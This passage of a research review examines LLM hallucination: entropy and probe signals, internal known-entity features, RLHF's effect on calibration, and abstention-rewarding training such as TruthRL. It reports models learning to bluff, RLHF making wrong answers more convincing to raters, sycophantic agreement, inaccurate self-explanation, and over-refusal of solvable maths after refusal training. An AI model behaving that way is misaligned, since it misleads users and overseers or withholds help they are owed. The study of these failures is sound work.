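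The method can also work on long answers, where a single score for the whole text is of little use. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but few other biographies online. Farquhar and colleagues split these into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and put those questions to GPT-4. Claims that its answers contradicted were more likely to be false. This detected errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

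Some of the method's mistakes come from how it groups answers. Asked when BSkyB's digital service was launched, Llama 2 sometimes gave 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The method put these in different groups, so it flagged a correct answer as a probable invention.

The last row of the table shows a more basic weakness. If a model learned a falsehood from its training text and repeats it every time, its entropy is zero, just as it is for a well-known truth. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only arbitrary errors, meaning those that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and not learned misconceptions or systematic failures of reasoning. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, makes the general point that agreement among a model's own samples supplies "no independent witness".

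This matters more if many errors are consistent. Farquhar and colleagues infer from their results that arbitrary errors were a main kind, since a method that could detect only those still beat methods that could detect other kinds. But they tested models from 2023. A newer model may have fewer plain gaps in its knowledge, and more of its remaining errors may be confident ones, like the choice of Einstein over Fermi in the experiment by Hu and colleagues.

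Semantic entropy also shows that a model's probabilities can indicate uncertainty that its reply doesn't express. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that models are better at knowing what they don't know than the earlier work on P(True) suggested, but "they just don't know they know".

### Probes and the activity inside the model

Researchers with access to the network can examine its activations, the numbers each layer computes on the way to an answer, instead of questioning the model. They can do this with a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input. To train one, they record the model's activations on many questions, mark its answers right or wrong, and fit the classifier to predict the marks. If a simple probe succeeds, the activations must contain information about whether the answer is right.

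Farquhar and colleagues included such a probe, using the activations of the last layer, in their comparison. Its average AUROC was 0.69, well below that of semantic entropy. It did even worse when the training and test questions came from different datasets, much as P(IK) did when it was moved from trivia to stories.

This limitation is serious because a probe may learn a shortcut that works only on its training set. If most of the film questions were hard and most of the geography questions easy, the probe could do well just by detecting which questions were about film. A signal that works across subjects would be more convincing, and *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports one.

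Researchers studied Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent the model's activations as a combination of features. Only a few of the many features are active at a time, and some correspond to recognisable things, such as a topic or a tone.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they searched for features that were active on one group and not on the other. The features that best separated the groups were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of entity. One was active on *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the made-up titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". As expected, the unknown-entity features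 were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training.

To test whether the features affect the model's answers or only accompany its ignorance, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the chat version of the model was answering questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every time, and also made it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it otherwise declined to discuss.

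The signal added in these interventions was about twice as large as the activations at that point, so the results show what the feature can do more than what it normally does. A second test gives better evidence of its normal role. Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's weights so that no part of it could produce the unknown-entity signal, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

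They also found part of the mechanism. When a model recalls a fact, certain components copy the relevant information from the name to the place where the answer begins. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduces these components' attention to the name, even for famous people.

### A default of not answering

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Although the base model's training favours a guess, the chat model declines to answer by default. A pathway that leads to "I don't have enough information" is active unless features for known entities suppress it.

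When the user asks about Michael Jordan, the known-entity features become active, the default refusal weakens, and Claude says he plays basketball. When the user asks about Michael Batkin, an unknown person, nothing suppresses the refusal. The researchers then activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, and Claude fairly consistently replied that he plays chess. Suppressing the "can't answer" features or those for unknown names had the same effect.

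The mechanism also fails without interference. If Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the known-entity features may still become active and switch off the refusal. Claude then makes up an answer. This could plausibly explain why a GPT model that had Craig Smith's profession and employers right made up awards for him, though nobody has traced how it produced that answer.

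Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. Understanding a single prompt took a few hours of human work. The Batkin result is therefore good evidence that this pathway exists, but much weaker evidence of how many of Claude's hallucinations it explains.

### Familiarity is not truth

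Both the Gemma and the Claude features respond to whether the model recognises a name. Recognition is a good guide to whether the model can answer when the person is famous or completely unknown, but the difficult questions are about people and things the model has only partial information about. Ferrando and colleagues excluded these from their data to get a clean comparison, so the sharp separation they report doesn't apply to such cases. A model's training data may include a lot about a physicist but not her birthday, and a feature that responds to her name can't show that the date is missing.

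Signals tied to the whole question do slightly better here. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features whose activity just before the model answered differed between right and wrong answers. The best one in an earlier Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation", which suggests that it represents missing information in general. By the bell-curve estimate, a cutoff on this feature that withheld a tenth of the right answers would also withhold about a third of the wrong ones.

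None of these signals detects truth. The belief that people use only 10% of their brains is false but very familiar, so a model that had absorbed it would probably recognise the topic, repeat the claim every time and rate it as true. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say". It's not obvious how a base model could learn that distinction, since its training text contains both the myth and the corrections.

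Some researchers have trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations, and a few of these probes also work on datasets they weren't trained on. Huang argues that this shows only that the label can be read from the activations. Showing that the model uses this information requires changing it and checking whether the model's answers change, with controls such as paraphrases and matched statements whose labels are reversed. Without such controls, a probe could succeed because the true statements in its training set were more familiar than the false ones. Testing it on familiar falsehoods and obscure truths would show whether it detects truth or familiarity.

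An internal signal that marks something as unknown may have little effect on a model's answers about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew particular players or films, and required a yes or no. It leaned towards "yes" even for entities that its own features marked as unknown, and steering those features changed its answers only slightly. Anthropic also found a mismatch in arithmetic. Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when asked how it did so, it describes the standard method of carrying the one. A model's account of its own knowledge may likewise imitate how people talk about theirs.

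### What this means for the feedback argument

The assumption that a model can detect its own ignorance is only partly true. It holds best for names that were not in the model's training data and less well for missing details about familiar subjects. It fails for falsehoods that the model learned as facts. Feedback can still correct these, but only one at a time and only if the rater knows the truth, because training cannot use the model's own uncertainty to find them.

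The evidence better supports Schulman's idea that training can connect existing knowledge to the decision to answer. Ferrando and colleagues found their features with a tool trained on the base model, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Fine-tuning apparently used a distinction that pre-training had already produced. This also supports Habib's view that the base model contains a useful signal, although calibration often gets worse in later training.

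Whether the lesson will generalise is less certain. Known-entity features work for players, films, cities and songs, but P(IK) and the probes lost much of their accuracy on some new subjects. Training on more kinds of question helped P(IK) considerably, so a developer with broad training data should get better results than these experiments did. Most of the models tested are also small or old by 2026 standards, and self-assessment improved with model size in Kadavath and colleagues' tests.

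An imperfect signal can't eliminate hallucinations "completely", in Sutskever's word, but it may be enough to reach human level. Suppose again that a person gets 30 of 100 hard questions right and 10 wrong, while a model gets 60 right and 35 wrong. Suppose also that the model could act on a signal as good as semantic entropy, with an AUROC of 0.79 and the same bell curves as before. To avoid 25 of its errors by abstaining, it would also have to abstain on about 17 questions it would have got right. It would end with 43 right and 10 wrong, which is 13 more right answers than the person with the same number of errors.

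## What human feedback has done to truthfulness

A model that can partly tell when it doesn't know something still has to learn to act on that, and Sutskever expected RLHF to teach this. A year before his forecast, OpenAI had published a large experiment with RLHF, in which human feedback made the model more truthful on one test. But later work found that post-training can also make a model's confidence a less reliable sign that it is right.

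### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for fine-tuning and ranked outputs to train a reward model. Fine-tuning used roughly 13,000 prompts, and the reward model used 33,000. OpenAI tested the model both after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, which makes it possible to separate their effects.

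In the best-known result, GPT-3 invented content in 41% of its outputs and InstructGPT in 21% on tasks such as summarization, where the output should contain only information from the supplied text. This is a gain in faithfulness rather than factuality, and it didn't come from reinforcement learning. The model trained only on example answers invented content less often than InstructGPT did, so the later reinforcement learning stage undid part of the improvement.

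TruthfulQA gave the opposite result. Its 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, invite common misconceptions. A reply like "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. The table shows results for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters. The standard prompt contained six example questions with answers, and the cautious prompt added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

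| Model | Prompt | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Standard | 25% | 3% | 72% |
| Example answers only | Standard | 27% | 24% | 49% |
| With reinforcement learning | Standard | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| InstructGPT | Standard | 69% | 2% | 29% |
| GPT-3 | Cautious | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| Example answers only | Cautious | 21% | 65% | 15% |
| With reinforcement learning | Cautious | 59% | 36% | 6% |
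| InstructGPT | Cautious | 32% | 30% | 39% |

InstructGPT also went through reinforcement learning, but OpenAI mixed in some pre-training text to protect its other abilities.

With the standard prompt, fine-tuning on example answers greatly reduced false answers, but almost entirely by making the model less informative. Reinforcement learning then nearly tripled the share of answers that were both true and informative, probably because raters recognise many common myths and GPT-3's training text contained corrections as well as the myths. Feedback then only has to make the model prefer the correction, which it can't do for a birthday that the training text never mentions.

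The cautious prompt produced something close to what Sutskever hoped for. Assuming the prompt changed only which questions the model answered, the model with pure reinforcement learning withheld about 77% of its wrong answers and 22% of its right ones. But it needed an explicit instruction to do this, and the same instruction made InstructGPT give more false answers.

These scores also come from other language models acting as graders. When people did the grading, Ouyang and colleagues described the improvement over GPT-3 as small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 at the same size. The test's designers had chosen some questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, but the gain was only a couple of points smaller on the other questions, so this selection explains little of the gain.

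### GPT-4's confidence after training

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on internal factual questions that the company had designed to be difficult. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from human feedback, because the two models also differed in pre-training.

TruthfulQA is more useful because OpenAI tested GPT-4 on it before and after RLHF. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but after RLHF it did much better. OpenAI did not check whether the test's questions were in the RLHF data, so some of the gain could be memorisation. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base and RLHF versions did equally well on average. Feedback seems to have changed which claims GPT-4 made more than it changed the model's knowledge, which fits Sutskever's view that pre-training supplies the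 knowledge.

The same report contains the best-known evidence of harm. Kalai and colleagues cite its calibration plots to show that the base model was well calibrated. Those plots use part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the post-trained model was much less well calibrated on the same questions. This is the loss that Habib described.

A model can become more truthful and less calibrated at the same time. Suppose a base model gets 70 of 100 questions right with 70% confidence in each answer, and a post-trained version gets 80 right with 99% confidence. The second model makes fewer errors, but its confidence implies about one error in 100 answers when there are actually 20.

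The MMLU test is limited to lettered options. It also compares GPT-4 before and after all post-training, so RLHF may not be the only cause of the loss of calibration. A poorly calibrated model may still contain the underlying information. If right answers still tend to get higher scores than wrong ones, developers can convert those scores into better probabilities. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes using the base model to correct the post-trained model's confidence without changing any parameters, though this doesn't correct false answers.

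### How raters can reward a guess

An invented example shows how human feedback could teach a model to bluff. Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a 30% chance of being right. Raters catch 40% of false answers, and they prefer any answer they don't recognize as false to "I don't know". In 100 comparisons with "I don't know", the guess wins 72 times, 30 because it is right and 42 because the rater misses the error. A reward model that reproduced this preference would score the guess about 0.9 points higher than "I don't know".

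More generally, if the guess is right with probability *p* and raters catch a share *c* of false answers, they prefer the guess to abstention with probability 1 − *c*(1 − *p*). In the example, raters would have to catch more than about 71% of false answers to prefer abstention more often than the guess.

| Chance the guess is right | Guess wins if raters catch 20% of errors | 40% | 80% | 100% | Catch rate needed for a draw |
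|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 64% | 28% | 10% | 56% |
| 30% | 86% | 72% | 44% | 30% | 71% |
| 60% | 92% | 84% | 68% | 60% | None is high enough |

The last row shows a problem that careful raters can't fix. Even if they catch every error, an answer with a 60% chance of being right will beat an abstention in 60% of comparisons. Counting wins penalizes an error only as much as it rewards a correct answer, so the highest confidence threshold it can set for answering is 50%, well below the 99% that the nurse checking a dose needed.

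Real raters don't always behave like this, and a reward model scores individual answers, so it can mark down any it detects as false. But false answers that neither the raters nor the reward model can detect will score as well as true ones.

Training can also lower the catch rate. Wen and co-authors found that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to evaluators working under a time limit. In the example, if the catch rate fell from 80% to 60%, the guess would win 58% of comparisons instead of 44%. Raters who catch enough wrong answers at the start of training might therefore miss too many by the end.

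Raters can also mistake agreement for truth. Sharma and co-authors found that raters and reward models often favour answers that agree with the user. According to Müller and colleagues, Sharma's team documented this sycophancy in five deployed assistants. A model that accepts a correction may therefore be agreeing with the user rather than correcting itself. If Craig Smith had objected to the awards invented for him, a sycophantic model would have withdrawn them, but it might also have withdrawn a real award if he had denied winning it.

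### Rewarding certainty or rewarding hedges

A reward model can also give higher scores to confident wording even when the confidence isn't justified. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) treats overconfidence after RLHF as a fault in the reward and tries to correct it there.

Human feedback can also make a model hedge too much. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward "epistemic humility", and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this caused the model's excessive hedging. A cannonball fired directly at a pumpkin at high speed would very probably make it explode, but when they asked InstructGPT what would happen, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

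Hedging didn't stop InstructGPT from making things up either. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it said that there was no clear answer, then described theories it attributed to unnamed experts, including one that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its meditative state. It added that no hard scientific evidence supported them, but it never rejected the question's false premise.

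Raters can easily see whether an answer contains a hedge, but to judge whether the hedge is justified, they need to know how likely the answer is to be right. Unless they can check this, telling them to reward humility may replace a model's habit of overconfidence with a habit of hedging needlessly.

### The Alignment Paradox

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence against post-training. It compares five base models of 7 to 15 billion parameters with their chat versions on 22,267 trivia questions. It measures confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens in its answer, and counts the wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these counts.

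| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, chat | Share of confident answers that are wrong, base | Share of confident answers that are wrong, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

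Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. This is partly because the chat models were confident more often, including when they were right. The last two columns allow for that and still show a large loss of reliability. When the models were at least 95% confident, each base model was right at least 96% of the time, compared with 74% to 89% for the chat models. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and judged 493 to be real falsehoods rather than grading mistakes.

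The study is weaker evidence about *human* feedback, because it compares models before and after all post-training. Huang and colleagues measured each stage separately in a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose developers had published their training recipe. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after fine-tuning on examples, 621 after training on preferences, and 852 after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. Preference training added the most errors, but every stage added some.

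The preference stage also differed from classic RLHF. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. For much of their work, Huang and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come mainly from AI models rather than people. They report that one of their results also held with Anthropic's human-preference data, but the study gives little reason to blame human raters in particular.

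Another problem is that the prompts asked for the answer "with only the entity name", so a model that might otherwise have said it wasn't sure had to name someone. In a separate test on 4,422 questions, the researchers told a Llama chat model to reply "I do not know" if it was not completely confident. This removed only 5.6% of the confident errors, but also about a third of the correct answers. That result is much worse than the one with InstructGPT's cautious prompt and suggests that permission to abstain is not enough.

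Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' parameters rather than to the chat format, but their counts don't support this. Llama-3-8B made 18 confident errors as a base model, 637 as a chat model in its usual format, and 108 as a chat model given a plain question. Removing the format eliminated about 85% of the increase for Llama-3-8B, about two thirds for Qwen3-8B, and about half for Mistral-7B. The comparison doesn't cleanly support either explanation, since the base models received two solved examples that the plain prompt lacked.

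The paper is also inconsistent about accuracy. In its main results, Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6% after post-training, but in its breakdown by question set, accuracy rises on both sets, from 28.5% to 38.2% and from 45.1% to 59.6%. Confident errors increase sharply in both versions, so the main finding probably holds, but the exact multiples deserve little weight.

Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of repeated answers, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in chat models, close to chance. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error, the chat models repeated the same false answer in 68% of cases. A low AUROC would be unsurprising if most of the answers compared were confident, because confident answers rarely vary. If the result holds more widely, though, a developer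 couldn't rely on disagreement among a chat model's answers to tell when it was guessing.

### Why preference training can overshoot

Huang and colleagues also offer an explanation for the growing confidence. DPO increases the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. They show that a larger gap between the two always lowers the training loss, so training keeps pushing to widen the gap, though more weakly as it grows. A model that lacks the relevant fact can still lower the loss by becoming more certain of the preferred answer.

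This argument assumes that each pair has one fixed verdict. If raters saw the same pair many times and split 72 to 28, the loss would be lowest at a finite gap that reflected their disagreement. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most of InstructGPT's comparisons, although contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A single label can't show this disagreement, so collecting several labels for each pair might help limit overconfidence.

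More training on the same preferences can make the problem worse. When Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on its preference data for eight passes instead of one, confident errors rose from 1,630 to 2,409 and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the general pattern in RLHF, where optimising for the reward model's score improves quality at first and then harms it, because the score is only a proxy for quality.

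Limiting the gap, more tightly when the original model was uncertain, reduced the damage. After eight passes, the model made 1,559 confident errors, 35% fewer than with ordinary DPO, and accuracy was still 47.6%. After one pass, the reduction was only about 2%. The method therefore mostly prevents harm from excessive training and does little about confident errors that were already there.

### Whether better feedback can repair the damage

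Defenders of RLHF can reply that these are faults of particular raters, instructions and reward models, and they can make a good case from InstructGPT. OpenAI asked its raters to prioritize helpfulness during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. It also generally told them to skip questions that required expertise they lacked, so the model got less feedback on some of the subjects where mistakes are hardest to see.

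A company could hire experts as raters, ask them to put truth first, and give them search tools and enough time. In the example above, if raters caught 80% of wrong guesses instead of 40%, a guess with a 30% chance of being right would win 44% of the time instead of 72%. Training would then discourage that guess instead of encouraging it.

Search tools help only if raters use them to check the answer. WebGPT's raters depended on citations, but Müller and colleagues warn that a citation is easier to display than to verify. They cite experiments in which explanations reduced people's overreliance on AI when the explanations made checking easier, but not when they only looked authoritative. In their own study, 193 people rated chatbots' answers from −1 to 1, and the average was 0.34 for factual accuracy but 0.18 for how well they could verify the sources. The researchers did not check the answers,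 so these figures measure people's impressions rather than the chatbots' reliability.

According to Müller and colleagues, Si and co-authors found that help from a language model made people better at checking claims, but made them worse when the model was convincingly wrong.

To take invented figures, suppose an assistant raises raters' catch rate to 90% for ordinary errors but lowers it to 20% for convincing ones. If a quarter of the errors are convincing, raters catch about 73% overall, just enough to make abstaining better than guessing in the earlier example. If training then favours convincing errors until they make up half of the total, the catch rate falls to 55% and guessing becomes the better choice again. An assistant that checks reliable documents instead of judging from memory should be less vulnerable to this.

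OpenAI already used AI graders when it trained GPT-4. People wrote rules for judging replies to sensitive requests, and a language model applied them, for example by distinguishing a clear refusal from an evasive one. This gave GPT-4 more precise feedback than a simple preference would have. Such rules help little with a false date, though, because it looks like a true one.

The best evidence for the defenders comes from experiments that changed the goal of training. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) trained a small Llama 2 model to express its confidence in long answers. Reinforcement learning improved both calibration and accuracy compared with fine-tuning on examples. The model was about as well calibrated as GPT-4, even though the smaller model got many more facts wrong. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't have to damage calibration if the reward accounts for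 it.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar success with DPO, the method that increased confident errors in the study by Huang and colleagues. Using DPO to train calibration first substantially improved the results, and then training for factuality improved them further. But when the researchers trained for both goals at once, correct claims came to outnumber false ones, so the model could do well by being highly confident about everything. Another reinforcement learning method, GRPO, also performed poorly, even when they used it for calibration alone.

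These experiments made calibration an explicit goal of training instead of leaving it to raters' general preferences. A fairer test of Sutskever's original idea would train the same model twice, once with ordinary raters and once with experts who had search tools and enough time, and then compare how often each version invented facts.

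## Training that rewards correct answers and admitted ignorance

A human rater may miss a wrong birth date, but a program that compares the reply with an answer key will usually catch it. Several groups have therefore trained models using such checks instead of human preferences. In the most successful experiments, the models gave far fewer wrong answers and only slightly fewer correct ones, though most of the evidence comes from small open models answering short questions.

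### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Schulman predicted that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't have would teach it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). To find out which facts the model already had, they collected 170 answers to each question, using ten prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. One unknown fact was the location of Benedict, which is in Hubbard County. The model placed it in Louisiana, Washington and other wrong places.

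They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized question sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy peaked, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and those facts did almost no harm.

After 50 passes, the model had learned all the unknown facts, but its test accuracy had dropped sharply. When every training fact was unknown, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early stop to 25.8%. On questions the base model had reliably answered correctly, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

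A simple formula predicted accuracy well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

*K* is the share of the training set that is known facts the model has learned to answer, and *U* is the same share for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and a model that has learned the whole set should score about 36.4%.

The harm also spread to kinds of question not in the training set. Learning the locations of unfamiliar places, for example, could make the model worse at naming founders. This supports Schulman's argument, since a general habit of answering without knowledge would carry over to other kinds of question.

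Gekhman and colleagues cite a related result from Lin and co-authors' FLAME project. Fine-tuning a model on text that a model had written with the help of retrieved documents made it less factual than fine-tuning on text written without them. The documents probably introduced facts that the model hadn't learned.

The most useful training facts were those the base model sometimes got right, such as the capital of Belize's Toledo District (Punta Gorda). Training on these raised accuracy on similar facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training only on well-known facts. Fine-tuning can evidently make a model more accurate on facts it only partly knows, as Sutskever's argument requires.

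### Habit or interference

Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the harm in newer open models but explained it differently. They taught a model which country each of a set of invented places was in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the harm came from a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of name should have caused about the same amount of harm.

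After the model learned 10,000 new facts, its accuracy on old facts had fallen by 10.3 points when the new facts used realistic names and by 2.1 points when they used random labels. After a million new facts, it had fallen by 39 points with realistic names and by no more than 4 with random labels. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece apparently disturbs what the model has stored about similar names, such as Milan.

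This is good evidence of interference, but it doesn't refute Schulman, who was mainly concerned with facts the model never learned. Random labels also look so unlike place names that the model may learn to handle them separately.

The forgetting is largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues penalized a model for drifting from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new ones. On Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and replies, the same penalty reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

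### Copying the labels on unfamiliar questions

Kang and colleagues tested Schulman's account on questions that the model couldn't answer. They trained Llama 2 7B on three versions of a trivia set:

- With correct answers throughout, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the label for unfamiliar questions, it increasingly abstained on unfamiliar test questions.
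- With the same number of "I don't know" labels placed at random, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

In a multiple-choice experiment, the correct answer to every unfamiliar training question was B or C. After training, the model favoured B and C on unfamiliar test questions, but still favoured the correct letter on familiar ones.

Kang and colleagues explain that a model that can't work out individual answers can still reduce its training loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. This resembles what Schulman described with film titles, and it suggests that developers can choose what a model does when it lacks a fact.

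### Refusal training

The obvious remedy is to find the questions a model can't answer and label them "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model. The table shows their results, converted to shares of all test questions.

| Label for unknown facts | Length of training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
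| Correct answer | Early stop | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Correct answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stop | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

When training stopped early, the new labels reduced right answers by about 7 points and wrong answers by about 35 points. They also prevented most of the damage from long training.

Other researchers have had worse results. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested R-Tuning, an established form of refusal training. Their version sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the label to "I don't know" if all were wrong. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions that comes with web pages for models allowed to search. When Llama 3.1 8B answered CRAG questions without those pages, R-Tuning reduced its wrong answers from 44.5% to 39.5%, but also reduced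 its right answers from 40.1% to 25.8%.

On school maths problems, the R-Tuned model declined 91.3% of the questions and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before this training. It had learned to decline obscure questions about the world, and was now also declining arithmetic it could do. Wei and colleagues were using R-Tuning as a baseline for their own method, so its developers might have got better results with it.

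Fixed labels also describe the model as it was before training, which is a weakness. When Wei and colleagues added fixed labels to their own method, wrong answers rose from 19.4% to 21.9%. They think this happened because the labels no longer matched what the model could answer.

### Preference pairs from checked answers

DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, doesn't need human raters. In an early example, Tian and co-authors used automatic fact-checking to rank the answers.

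Wei and colleagues built their preference pairs from checked short answers. If the model had never answered a question correctly, they preferred "I don't know" to a wrong answer. Otherwise, they preferred a right answer to a wrong one.

One round of DPO barely changed Llama's behaviour. On CRAG with web pages, its wrong-answer rate was 43.5% before training and 43.7% after. Wei and colleagues then repeated the process, each time building new pairs from the updated model. The rate fell to 29.5% in the third repetition but rose to 33.9% in the fourth. Updating the pairs helped, which suggests letting the model learn continuously from its own answers.

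### A three-way reward

TruthRL does this with reinforcement learning. The model answers a question several times, another language model compares each answer with the reference, and the reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compares each reward with the average for that question:

push = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

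The answer becomes more likely in future if the push is positive and less likely if it is negative. The table shows the pushes for groups of four answers. For comparison, it includes a right-or-wrong reward that gives −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers.

| Four answers to one question | Push on "I don't know", right-or-wrong reward | Push on "I don't know", three-way reward | Push on a wrong answer, three-way reward |
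|---|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | 0 | +1.7 | −0.6 |
| 1 right, 2 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| 2 right, 1 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | −1.0 | −0.3 | −1.5 |

A reward that only separates right answers from wrong ones never favours "I don't know". The three-way reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The average for a group of responses to the same question is then the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so training favours abstention exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones. Nobody has to label what the model doesn't know, and the balance shifts towards answering as the model improves.

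Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG and tested it on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions. These are the closed-book averages, with abstentions calculated from the other two columns:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model with no further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
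| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The last two rows are the best evidence so far for the claim by Kalai and colleagues that scoring makes models guess. Both training runs used the same starting model, questions and algorithm, and differed only in the reward for abstaining. One model never abstained, and the other abstained on almost half the questions.

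The three-way model gave about 16% fewer right answers and 68% fewer wrong ones than the model that always answered. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85 by the bell-curve estimate used earlier for confidence signals. Training therefore seems to have used whatever signal the model had well.

Adjusting the reward for abstaining also changes how readily a model answers. Wei and colleagues tried three values of this reward on CRAG, this time with web pages. The second column gives the chance of being right above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

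| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 replaced 6.1 points of right answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones with abstentions. About 63% of the answers given up would therefore have been right, which is between the two break-even points, as expected. The match is only approximate because these are separate training runs, but the model does seem to respond to the penalty for an error.

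Part of the improvement comes from more right answers rather than more abstentions. CRAG includes questions with two candidate answers, such as which of two things is larger. On these, wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, right answers rose from about 50% to 69%, and abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 100 such questions, but the result is encouraging because Hu and colleagues found that models often choose wrongly between two candidates even when they have the relevant facts.

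### When only correct answers earn a reward

In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, the right-or-wrong reward that developers commonly use for reasoning models raised right answers by 4.6 points. But it also eliminated abstentions and raised wrong answers by 10.2 points. Song and co-authors call this side effect of reinforcement learning the "hallucination tax".

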